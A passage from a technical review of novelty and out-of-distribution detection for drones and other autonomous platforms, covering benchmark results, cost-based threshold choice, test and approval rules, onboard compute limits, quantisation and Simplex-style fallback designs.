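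The left-out vehicles, already hard to detect, became harder to detect with fewer labelled images. AUROC was 76.2% with ten images per type and 56.0% with one. Detection of the easier kinds of novelty hardly changed, so a test that uses only noise and digits would not show how scarce data affects the detection of new vehicles.

Inkawhich then tested known vehicles seen from 30 degrees after training at 17. A classifier of four types, with 25 labelled images of each, still named 81% of them correctly. But their novelty scores overlapped heavily with those of the left-out vehicles at ordinary angles, so a threshold low enough to catch most unknown vehicles would also flag most of the known ones at the new angle. Inkawhich concluded that this design cannot both detect new types well and tolerate a new viewing angle, which is a serious limitation for an aircraft that cannot choose its approach.

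Results also depend on which vehicles are unknown. Lee and Kim trained a network on five MSTAR vehicle types and treated the other five as novel, then swapped the two groups. The known vehicles were first a self-propelled howitzer and four armoured infantry or scout vehicles, then two tanks, a truck, a bulldozer and an anti-aircraft gun. Each network had roughly 450 training images. After the swap, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 91% to 45%, slightly worse than guessing, and the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 88% to 63%.

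With the Mahalanobis score and thresholds set from the training data, the system caught 80% of unknown vehicles before the swap and 9% after it. It handled 85 to 86% of known vehicles correctly in both arrangements, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

Lee and Kim's remedy replaces each image's features with their differences from stored features of each known class. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 45% to 63% in the bad arrangement but lowered it from 91% to 87% in the good one, and it lowered the nearest-neighbour AUROC in both. Neither of the original scores was consistently better. In another arrangement, with three types unknown, nearest neighbours scored 91% and the Mahalanobis score was 46%. An average over several arrangements would be more informative than a single result, but a crew still couldn't use it to tell which case the next unknown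 vehicle will resemble.

### Finding targets in sea clutter

Novelty detection is simpler when anything unusual is worth reporting. For the maritime radar autoencoder of Rouzoumka and colleagues, the novel input is the target itself. Its clearest gains came in simulations. They also tested it on two real recordings of the sea off South Africa, with the false alarm rate set at 1%.

On the unprocessed recordings, the autoencoder alone needed stronger target echoes than the best conventional detector to reach the same detection rate. The researchers then normalised the recordings and combined the autoencoder's p-values with those of a conventional detector. In the hardest case, echoes with no Doppler shift, the combination detected targets about 1 to 2 decibels weaker than the best conventional detector could in one recording, and 0.5 to 1 decibel weaker in the other. One decibel is about a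 26% difference in power, so the gain is useful but modest.

A 1% false alarm rate is also high for radar. The recordings cover 96 distance cells, and the method divides returns into 16 Doppler bins, which correspond to different speeds. Testing every combination of cell and bin would produce about 15 false alarms per look at an empty sea.

### Images from drones and aircraft

A drone with an air-to-air camera has to avoid unknown objects but can ignore odd-looking patches of cloud or ground, which is the object-detection problem described earlier. *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection* (Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos, 2025) adds a small network that classifies each box from an object detector as a known object, an unknown object or background. The network uses the detector's confidence and a measure of how well the box's features fit each known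 class.

On images from real flights, the two-way version of this network separated known from unknown objects with an AUROC of 89.7%. When set to detect 95% of unknown objects, it also wrongly flagged 31% of known objects as unknown.

Even this result depended on training with examples of the same unknown objects that appear in the flights. When the researchers used substitutes, AUROC fell to 86.7% with objects from everyday photographs, 83.5% with artificial features and 82.3% with images from another drone dataset. A simpler method from *Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection* (2025), which needs no such training, scored higher than all three, at 87.4%. With the everyday photographs, the three-way version still separated background from objects (about 95%), but its AUROC for known against unknown objects was only 72%.

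Out-of-distribution detection is no easier on aerial images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one public collection of civilian aerial scenes and tested them on others, using only the scene types the collections share. On one of the new collections, the accuracy of a small ResNet fell from 98% to 84%. Six per-image scores, including softmax and Mahalanobis, separated the old images from the new ones with AUROCs of only 71 to 77%. Their FPR95 was 83 to 88%, where guessing would give 95%.

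The ResNet still classified 84% of the new images correctly, so even a perfect novelty detector would have flagged more than five correct answers for every wrong one. Statistical tests that compared a batch of images with the training data did better, and one consistently detected the change from batches of only 16 images. The measure counts only batches from the new collection, so it gives no false alarm rate.

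### No public results from operational platforms

All these tests used stored datasets. No armed force or manufacturer appears to have published detection and false alarm rates for a novelty detector on an operational platform, and figures for infrared imagery, which many drones rely on at night, are hard to find. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Demonstrates OOD Classification for Automated Object Detection* describes a commercial filter for real-time video that discards objects the model should not classify. The announcement claims fewer false positives but doesn't state how many real targets the filter discards.

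Field results could be better than these because a platform observes an object many times and can combine sensors. They could also be worse because weather, worn sensors and unfamiliar terrain occur together. The public tests also cover only accidental novelty, but an opponent can deliberately choose inputs that resemble the training data.

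## Setting the threshold for a mission

Adjusting a detector's threshold to miss fewer out-of-distribution inputs causes more false alarms, and which error matters more depends on the mission. Decision theory provides a rule for choosing the best threshold if someone can quantify the harm from each error.

### The cost rule

Suppose a missed novel input causes a loss of C_miss, a false alarm causes a loss of C_false, and correct decisions cause no loss. A fraction π of inputs is novel. Let p_novel(x) and p_familiar(x) be the likelihoods of input x among novel and familiar inputs.

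If the detector accepts x, the expected cost is proportional to π × p_novel(x) × C_miss. If it flags x, the expected cost is proportional to (1 − π) × p_familiar(x) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when

p_novel(x) / p_familiar(x) > (1 − π)C_false / (πC_miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and the right side is the best threshold for it. The surveillance drone encounters 49 familiar objects for every novel one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the drone should flag any object that is more than 4.9 times as likely among novel objects as among familiar ones.

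Engineers can't calculate this ratio exactly because they don't know what the novel objects will look like. They use the novelty score instead, which works to the extent that higher scores correspond to higher ratios.

The table covers one sortie of 2,000 objects, 40 of them novel. The last three columns give the total harm from errors, measured in false alarms, under three assumptions about how bad a miss is.

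| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Miss costs 0.5 | Miss costs 3 | Miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 40 | 0 | 20 | 120 | 800 |
| Strict | 16 | 20 | 28 | 68 | 340 |
| Sensitive | 4 | 98 | 100 | 110 | 178 |

Switching from the strict to the sensitive setting catches 12 more novel objects and adds about 78 false alarms. The sensitive setting is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 0.8 times as bad as a false alarm, using no detector is better than using either setting.

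The break-even point also depends on how common novel objects are. If their share rose from 2% to 10%, the sensitive setting would be better whenever a miss was more than 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the share fell to 0.2%, a miss would have to be about 67 times as harmful.

### Chow's rule and doubtful labels

The cost rule treats every flag on a familiar object as a loss. But if the classifier would have mislabeled the object, the flag prevented an error. Selective classification handles this case by letting a classifier abstain on familiar inputs it is likely to get wrong.

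The standard method, Chow's rule, dates from 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, the classifier should answer only when its most likely class has a probability above 1 − c. In the example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the classifier needs a probability above 80%. At exactly 80%, answering has an expected penalty of 0.2, the same as abstaining.

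Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to a known class. Suppose a classifier knows only tanks and trucks. One object has a 45% chance of being a tank, 45% of being a truck and 10% of being something new. For another object, the chances are 9%, 1% and 90%. The classifier considers only the known classes, so even if it is accurate about those, it gives "tank" 50% for the first object and 90% for the second. With an 80% threshold, it would abstain on the first object and call the second a tank, although the second is probably something new. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some cases no confidence threshold gives the best decisions.

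They derive a rule that covers both reasons to abstain, as do Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. In the notation used above, the system should abstain when

r(x) + C_miss × π/(1 − π) × p_novel(x)/p_familiar(x) > C_false

where r(x) is the expected cost of the classifier's answer if the input is familiar. C_miss is now the extra cost of labelling a novel input instead of abstaining on it. If there are no novel inputs, the middle term disappears and Chow's rule remains. If the classifier never errs on familiar inputs, r(x) is zero and the cost rule remains.

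Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 on any object and a needless abstention has a loss of 0.2. If the classifier has 100% confidence in its label, the drone should abstain when the likelihood ratio is above 9.8. At 85% confidence, the threshold falls to 2.45. A slightly unusual object can therefore justify abstention when confidence in its label is low.

On synthetic data, Franc and colleagues tested a score that combines novelty with the risk of mislabelling. They required each system to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. Among the accepted familiar inputs, 15.7% were mislabelled with a pure novelty score and 13.3% with the combined score, although both scores had an AUROC of 88%. A score based only on the risk of mislabelling could not meet both limits.

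### Target nomination and close-in defence

In target nomination, a system proposes objects for people to consider striking. A miss means the system gives an unfamiliar object, perhaps a civilian vehicle, a familiar label such as "tank". If nobody catches the mistake, people may strike the wrong object. A false alarm usually takes up some of an analyst's time or delays a strike on a real target. Most people would consider a miss far more than 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which favours the sensitive setting or an even lower threshold.

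That conclusion assumes that analysts examine each alert properly. The sensitive setting produces 134 alerts per sortie, of which 98 are false, so analysts may start to dismiss alerts. The harm from a miss also depends on the label the system assigns. Calling an unfamiliar ambulance a tank is more dangerous than calling it a truck, if trucks are not targets. A system could therefore use a lower threshold for objects it labels as targets.

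In close-in defence against missiles, a false alarm can be worse than a missed detection. If a flag makes a ship's defensive gun hold fire, a false alarm on a familiar missile may let it through, and there may be no time to ask an operator. Firing on an unfamiliar object could still be disastrous if it is a friendly aircraft, but when friendly aircraft are known to be elsewhere, a high threshold or no detector may be the better choice.

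Even a correct flag can do harm in this case if it makes the gun hold fire, because a missile of an unfamiliar type is still a threat. Franc and colleagues assume that acting on a novel input is worse than abstaining on it. If holding fire is worse, that assumption fails and no threshold can make the flag useful. Designers would have to change the response to a flag, for example by having the gun rely on the object's speed and heading when its appearance is unfamiliar.

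The cost of abstaining, c, can also change within seconds. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which c depends on the input. For example, c could rise as a missile approaches. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the confidence the system needs to act would fall from 80% to 40%.

### What nobody knows before deployment

A commander, a lawyer and a pilot may disagree about how many false alarms to accept to prevent one wrongful strike. Franc and colleagues note that such errors are hard to weigh against each other because their harms are often measured in different physical units. They instead propose setting limits on the error rates and, within those limits, minimising labelling errors on the familiar inputs that the system accepts. This method also works when the share of novel inputs is unknown. Hodge and colleagues likewise want developers to specify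 a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

Rate limits make a requirement testable, but the programme office must still judge how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If it chooses the strict setting over the sensitive one, it has in effect decided that a miss is less bad than 6.5 false alarms. The limits may also be impossible to meet. For example, no threshold on this drone's detector gives 90% detection with 1% false alarms.

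The share of novel inputs is hard to estimate in advance, and an opponent can change it by fielding new equipment. *SCOD* (2024) shows that abstention rules face the same learnability problem as novelty detectors when only familiar data is available, and proposes adding an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel data. Images from the first flights over a new area would be such a mixture, but they become available only after the drone starts work.

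A change of task can also make a threshold's reference set outdated. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that switches from cleaning a hospital to delivering medicine there, and so encounters different things in the same building. If a similar change doubled the drone's false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, the crew would get 196 false alarms per sortie instead of 98.

Testing the threshold on novel examples helps only if the novel inputs encountered later resemble them, as ODIN showed by detecting some image collections better than others. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that detectors with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images missed between 32% and 91% of novel ones in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 tests.

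### Fixed, mission-selected and adaptive thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to test and explain, but it is based on a single judgment of how serious each kind of error is and a single estimate of what share of inputs will be novel. If the same drone nominates targets one week and maps flood damage the next, the threshold will probably be wrong for one of the two jobs.

With mission-selected thresholds, testers approve several settings, each with a test record, and someone picks one before each flight. The choice can reflect how harmful false alarms and missed detections would be on that mission, and how much unfamiliar input is expected. The main risks are picking the wrong setting and forgetting to change it when the mission changes.

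Engineers can also calibrate a monitor's threshold with trials in the conditions they expect. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft that taxied using a network trained on images from clear mornings. In 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's position estimates immediately became worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. Sinha and colleagues then set a monitor's threshold using trials that included such conditions. This took far fewer examples than retraining the network.

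Suppose the network fails in 19 trial runs, and engineers set the threshold just below the lowest novelty score recorded for any of those failures. If the network fails in another run under the same conditions, the chance that the monitor misses it is at most 1 in 20. Counting whole runs avoids a weakness of the Vanderbilt monitor, which treated neighbouring frames as independent evidence. The bound is not guaranteed to hold if conditions change, for example from rain in the trials to snow on the mission. If the novelty score separates failures from harmless inputs poorly, a threshold low enough to catch every trial failure will also flag many harmless inputs.

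*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a method for adaptive thresholds, which change during use.

1. The system starts by flagging everything, and an expert decides whether each flagged input is really novel.
2. Once the system begins to accept inputs, the expert also checks a random fraction p of them. Each novel input found this way counts as 1/p inputs, to represent those that nobody checked.
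3. The system estimates what share of novel inputs each possible threshold would miss, and adds a safety margin that shrinks as labels accumulate.
4. It chooses the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays below a limit, such as 5%.

If conditions are stable, the method keeps the miss rate below the limit with high probability. But with 1,000 candidate thresholds, the published formula for the margin implies that the method would need about 4,500 identified novel objects to guarantee a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. Collecting them would take more than 110 sorties, and an expert would have to examine all 2,000 objects from each sortie.

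Yamada and colleagues extend the method by retraining the novelty score on the novel inputs that experts have identified. In benchmark tests, this let the system accept more familiar inputs while keeping misses below the limit. When the kind of novelty changed, misses rose above the limit until the system adapted. A military crew might be in most danger during that period, because a new weapon has just appeared.

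A detector that adapts without expert labels can come to treat novel objects as familiar. Suppose the drone uses the distance to the 50th-nearest stored image as its novelty score, and automatically stores every unflagged image. If all the novel objects are launchers of one new type, the sensitive setting misses four per sortie, so the store contains 52 of them after 13 sorties. If their features lie close together, new images of the launcher will then score as familiar. With the strict setting, the same happens after only four sorties. A system that adjusts its threshold to keep the number of alerts constant has a related fault, because it becomes less sensitive as novel objects become more common.

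Expert labels reduce this danger if the expert can recognise the new object and checks enough unflagged images. Randomly checking 1% of the drone's unflagged objects means reviewing about 19 images per sortie. With four misses per sortie, this check would find one missed object every 25 sorties on average.

### Who may change a setting

US test guidance covers changes to fielded systems but gives no specific rule for novelty thresholds. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires an independent test set that includes out-of-distribution samples. Testers must keep this set from the developers, so developers can't tune a threshold to it. Program managers must define the criteria that trigger new testing after fielding, and test organisations must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer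 mode. The manual does not specify who may change a threshold.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) quotes the rules on retesting in Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. Changes made after initial operational testing must undergo appropriate testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's operational test director can require tailored tests of each new or revised operating state. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which sets out how a system moves between operating states, may require new operational testing of the whole system. The directive covers only weapon systems, but the guidebook recommends applying the same principles to other autonomous systems.

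It is unclear whether a new threshold counts as a change to that matrix. The system keeps the same operating states, such as normal operation and fallback, but moves between them under different conditions. Under one reasonable reading, only settings outside the tested range need further tests. Continuous adaptation fits this framework poorly because each update could create an untested setting.

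The amount of retesting should depend on what changed. If only the threshold moves, engineers can recalculate the detection and false alarm rates from stored scores without flying again, but they need new trials to find out how more frequent fallbacks affect the drone's route or the crew's workload. Retraining the novelty score requires more retesting, because the new score can rank every input differently. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that machine-learning failures can be scattered among conditions that work well, so good average results may hide them. For systems that keep learning, it calls for repeat tests to cover worst-case as well as average performance.

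The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, so it makes sense for the commander responsible for the mission to choose among the tested settings, and for testers to decide which settings are available. Leaving the choice to operators alone is risky because they see false alarms but not misses. If a crew switched the drone from sensitive to strict, its alerts would fall from 134 to about 44 per sortie, and the share that were correct would rise from 27% to 55%. The detector would miss four times as many novel objects, but to the crew it would seem to have improved.

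## Computing, power and delay limits on board

Even a detector with a well-chosen threshold is useful only if it produces a result before the platform has to act. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds, and in that time the onboard computer also has to find objects, track them and help with navigation. A bigger computer would be faster, but it would add weight, drain the battery faster and produce more heat.

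Researchers often test drone software on Nvidia's Jetson modules, small boards that combine a processor (CPU), a graphics chip (GPU) and shared memory. The specifications below come from *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) and, for the Orin NX, from *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026).

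| Module | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 7–15 W |
| Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB | 10–40 W |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 32 GB | 10–30 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 15–60 W |

An object detector alone can use up the 33 ms. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a network for detecting small objects in drone images that takes 41.2 ms per image on an Orin Nano and draws 11.4 W. A simpler network, YOLOv10n, takes 31.2 ms, which leaves 2 ms for everything else. On an AGX Orin, LAF-YOLOv10 needs only about 15 ms.

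Better software can cut processing time on the same hardware. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports that converting a fruit detector with TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for speeding up neural networks, cut its time per image on an Orin Nano Super from about 29 ms to 6.2 ms. The module stayed below 55°C with fixed cooling, but it would probably run hotter in a sealed housing in desert sun. Lowering the power limit can increase energy use. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a Jetson used 73% more energy per cucumber in its 7 W mode than in its 15 W mode.

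### What each score costs

Suppose a classifier computes 256 features and has ten classes. The usual unit of cost is the multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition.

Softmax and energy scores reuse the ten logits, so they add almost no computation. A Mahalanobis score can first "whiten" the features, which rescales them so that ordinary distance equals Mahalanobis distance. Whitening takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 multiply-adds, and measuring the distance to ten class means takes another 2,560. A nearest-neighbour score over 50,000 stored examples takes 50,000 × 256 = 12.8 million multiply-adds, and the stored features fill 51 megabytes at four bytes per number.

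| Score | Extra multiply-adds per object | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or energy | Almost none | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis | 68,000 | 0.3 MB |
| Nearest neighbours | 12.8 million | 51 MB |
| Five-model ensemble | Four more runs of the network | Four more copies of the network |

ResNet-18, a common small image classifier, needs about 1.8 billion multiply-adds per image. The nearest-neighbour search adds around 1% to that, while an ensemble of five networks adds 400%. Five copies of the fruit detector would take 31 ms, which just meets the deadline but leaves no time for navigation.

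Reading the stored features from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) lists the Orin Nano Super's memory bandwidth as 102 gigabytes per second, so reading 51 megabytes takes at least half a millisecond. Searching separately for each of 20 objects in a frame would take at least 10 milliseconds, but comparing all 20 during a single pass through memory avoids most of that delay.

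Monitors that run a second network need far more computation than any of these distance scores. Vanderbilt's autoencoder, for example, took eight times as long to run as the network it monitored.

### Trials on small robots

*Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a novelty detector could stop a small wheeled robot before it hit something. The robot's only computer was a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap hobby board. The detector, a variational autoencoder, was trained on images of clear lanes, so an obstacle in the lane counted as novel. The robot drove towards an obstacle placed 70 cm ahead, ten times for each of four obstacles.

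The robot stopped in time in 35 of the 40 runs. In every run, at least one image taken before the robot reached the obstacle scored above the threshold, but in the five collisions the result came too late. The detector took a median of 0.54 seconds per image, but the last two checks before each collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds. The robot's operating system did not guarantee when a task would finish.

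The detector always took the newest image and dropped those that arrived while it was busy, so it checked only about seven images per run. The threshold was also so low that about a fifth of familiar images would exceed it. Every run had an obstacle, so the trial did not measure how often the robot would stop for no reason.

In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) used a later robot with a 2 GB Jetson Nano and a real-time version of Linux. Three programs shared the computer: a lane follower, an object detector and a novelty detector that looked for unfamiliar motion. The robot stopped when the researchers dropped confetti to imitate snow. The novelty detector averaged 53 ms per check when it ran alone, but when all three programs ran, the researchers could guarantee a response only within 800 ms. The object detector slowed down most, probably because the memory was full and the computer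 kept moving data to and from storage.

Memory is also a problem for the detector that Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) describe in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*. The detector is a variational autoencoder that compresses each image into 30 variables, and the researchers used only the five that responded most to changes such as rain and brightness. That made detection more accurate and cut the time per image from about 400 ms to 74 ms, just short enough for a simulated car that captured 13 images a second. But the detector used 2.49 GB of memory, more than the Jetson Nano on the confetti robot has. The researchers imitated an embedded board by limiting a desktop computer to one processor core, so the detector may be slower on a real board.

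Even at 74 ms per image, this detector took an average of 12.6 frames, or about a second, to raise an alarm, because it accumulates evidence over time. *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) converts such delays into distance for a vehicle at 100 km/h, which travels 28 metres in one second. At that speed, the surveillance drone would travel the following distances during the delays in these trials.

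| Delay | Distance |
|---|---|
| One frame at 30 frames a second, 33 ms | 0.9 m |
| Motion detector running alone, 53 ms | 1.5 m |
| Raspberry Pi, median check, 0.54 s | 15 m |
| Motion detector sharing the computer, up to 0.8 s | 22 m |
| Ramakrishna's detector, average time to alarm, 0.97 s | 27 m |
| Raspberry Pi, slowest check before a collision, 1.33 s | 37 m |

Faster hardware does not shorten the time a system spends collecting evidence. The acoustic fault detector mentioned above takes about 20 ms on an Orin Nano, but it needs two seconds of rotor sound for each check. *Normalise or condition?* (2026) describes a voice-command network on a drone's Orin NX that processes each 100 ms step in 3.2 ms. The system waits for two steps to agree before it acts, so the total delay is about 200 ms. The network runs on two CPU cores and leaves the GPU free for vision, which would also suit a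 small novelty detector. Small networks like this one ran slower on the GPU with Nvidia's basic software than on the CPU, because starting each GPU task took longer than the calculation.

The classifier and the detector share a computer, so engineers can tune them together. A slower detector may be more accurate, but it leaves the classifier less time. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, tuned both to minimise the estimated risk of an accident. This lowered the risk by 42% without increasing hardware use, although the figure comes from a risk model, not accident counts.

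### Shrinking the detector

Engineers compress a network in three main ways. Quantisation stores its numbers with fewer bits, pruning sets the least important weights to zero, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) tests all three on a detector of unusual brightness. Eight-bit quantisation reduced the detector's size from 67 MB to about 18 MB, and one version had a higher AUROC than the original's 85%. Distilling the detector into a network with one fewer layer cut the number of weights from 17 million to 7 million.

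Pruning was harder to judge because AUROC dropped sharply once Bansal and colleagues had removed about half of the network, but the training error did not rise until they had removed about 60%. Engineers who watched only the training error would have pruned too far. To avoid this, the researchers checked each compressed version on novel images, so their method needs such images at design time.

Those examples have to cover every kind of novelty that matters. When Yuhas and colleagues shrank the input images to 26 × 26 pixels in their 2022 study, a detector still recognised unusual brightness with an AUROC of 82%, but on rain it scored 50%, the same as guessing. By choosing better settings, they cut one detector's response time by 37.5% with a 3.5% loss of AUROC, and another's by 51.2% with a 0.7% loss.

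A modest drop in AUROC can mean a large drop in detection at a low false alarm rate. In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) removed half of the neurons from each layer of a detector. This cut its size from 12.4 to 4.4 MB and its time per image on a Jetson Nano's CPU from 132 to 54 ms. Its AUROC for rain fell from 97% to about 86%, which the researchers describe as preserving performance. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for benchmark results, that drop would reduce detection at a 1% false alarm rate from 63% to 21%.

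A nearest-neighbour detector also needs less memory and computation if it stores fewer examples. Keeping a random 1% of the 50,000 would reduce the stored data to half a megabyte and the search to 128,000 multiply-adds. But if the detector used the 50th-nearest example in the full set, the equivalent rank in the smaller set would be 0.5. It would have to use the nearest example instead, which would make it more vulnerable to mislabelled images. A rare view with only 20 stored examples would probably disappear from the set, and the detector would then flag familiar vehicles seen from that angle.

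### Checking fewer frames or fewer layers

A platform that can't check every frame can skip some. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (2026) simulated this for a system that reports events in drone video. An Orin Nano could keep up with only every seventh frame, and at that rate the system found 28% of the events. In a related comparison, reducing the rate from 30 to 5 frames a second lowered accuracy on location from 74% to 55% and on counting from 35% to 20%. Accuracy on cases where nothing happened rose from 84% to 92%, presumably because a system reports less when it processes fewer frames.

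Those losses apply to events, which can be brief. Fog that lasts for minutes would still be there at the next check. Skipping frames also makes successive checked frames less alike, which helps a monitor that treats them as separate evidence. But three strange frames in a row would then span almost half a second instead of 0.07 seconds.

Trying to process every frame can cause long delays. When an Orin Nano received all 30 frames a second in one test, unprocessed frames piled up and the median delay reached 92 seconds. A drone flying at 100 km/h would travel more than 2.5 km in that time.

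An early-exit network has extra classifiers partway through and saves time by skipping the remaining layers once one classifier is confident enough. If an early classifier is confidently wrong about a novel object, the later layers that might have revealed the error don't run. A monitor can instead run all the classifiers and look for disagreement, but then the network no longer saves time.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, argue that early exits also suit microcontrollers poorly, because they use extra memory and rely on softmax confidence. Their alternative adds small predictors that estimate a layer's output from the previous layer's. A large prediction error suggests that something is wrong. The predictors take up a few tens of kilobytes and add about 2% more multiply-adds. The method was typically 40–60% smaller and 25–35% faster than early-exit and ensemble methods,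 several of which did not fit in memory. Its AUROC for detecting failures was about 90% on small public datasets of images and spoken words.

### Monitors on dedicated chips

A monitor can run on its own circuit instead of taking time from the main processor. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes one built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. It checks whether eight simple measurements, such as the variation in pixel values and the network's confidence, are within their normal ranges. The check takes two clock cycles, about 15 billionths of a second, and the chip uses an estimated 0.15 W. These figures exclude computing the eight measurements, which the prototype does on an ordinary processor.

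At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the monitor flagged only 13.6% of images of house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 76% of images with severely altered contrast, but only 15% of those with heavy fog and 4% of those with heavy snow. A Mahalanobis score on 232 measurements, used instead, flagged only 5.4% of the house numbers. The weakness therefore lies mainly in what the monitor measures, and a faster chip would not fix it.

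Dedicated circuits can also make timing predictable. In *Optimizing Transformer Neural Network for Real-Time Outlier Detection on FPGAs* (2026), an outlier detector took a constant 37 microseconds on an FPGA. On a CPU it averaged 353 microseconds and varied with the load. Constant timing would have helped the braking robot, which crashed when its checks ran slowly.

### Why a quantised model needs a new threshold

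Quantisation rounds a network's weights, and often its intermediate results, which slightly changes every score. The novelty score may change even when the label stays the same. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves that the top answer cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the two highest logits.

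In the earlier example, a tank had logits of 12, 9 and 9 and an energy of −12.09. The highest logit leads by 3, so shifting each logit by 1.4 cannot change the label. If all three fall by 1.4, the classifier still gives "tank" a probability of 91%, but the energy rises to −10.69. With a threshold of −11, the detector would flag a familiar tank as out-of-distribution.

Feature-distance scores may be affected even more, because they depend on the positions of features inside the network. *HOLE* (2025) found that 8-bit quantisation substantially altered the arrangement of one image model's features, although accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%. Quantisation can also reduce accuracy under changed conditions while leaving it almost unchanged on familiar images. In *Recti-Q* (2026), 4-bit quantisation barely affected accuracy on ordinary test images, but one model lost more than four percentage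 points on sketches.

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten vision-language models and found that quantisation sometimes improved novelty detection. In nearly 40% of the 8-bit tests, it made the models' confidence match their accuracy more closely. But quantising a model without further training usually left its logits wrongly scaled.

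Engineers can correct for the shift in three steps:

1. Convert the classifier and detector into the exact form that will run on board.
2. Run the familiar training and reference images through this version, and recompute any class means, covariances or stored features.
3. Score the reference images again and set the threshold at the same percentile as before.

Yuhas and colleagues had to regenerate their reference scores in this way for the 8-bit detectors in their 2022 study. Recalibration restores the intended false alarm rate on inputs like the reference images, but it can't recover information lost in rounding. Engineers therefore also need to measure the detection rate of the converted version, preferably on the real hardware. The developers of the drone's voice-command network did this by replaying test recordings on the flight computer, where the network made the same decisions as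 on a desktop.

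## Switching to a fallback: Simplex and runtime assurance

A timely novelty flag helps only if the platform has something safer to do. A target recogniser can withhold its label, but the response is harder when the learned component helps to steer, because the platform keeps moving while control switches to the fallback. The standard design for this switch is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Its roots go back at least to *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). According to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, Simplex combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

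In a sorting program that illustrates the idea, a fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again, so the user gets a correct list however bad the fast program is. A vehicle can't rely on redoing the work in this way, because by the time a check fails it may already be too close to a wall to stop.

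### The parts of the design

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, divide a Simplex system into the vehicle itself and four other parts:

- The primary controller does the job well, but engineers cannot fully verify it. It can be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot.
- The backup controller continuously computes a safe response, such as braking.
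- The monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit.
- The decision logic chooses which controller's commands reach the vehicle.

Runtime assurance is the broader name for designs that can override an unverified controller during operation. Some of them adjust a command instead of replacing it. At each moment they solve

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to u keeping the vehicle safe

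where u is the command that reaches the vehicle and u_desired is the one the primary controller asked for. Where a Simplex switch would brake hard, such a filter might only trim a drone's speed.

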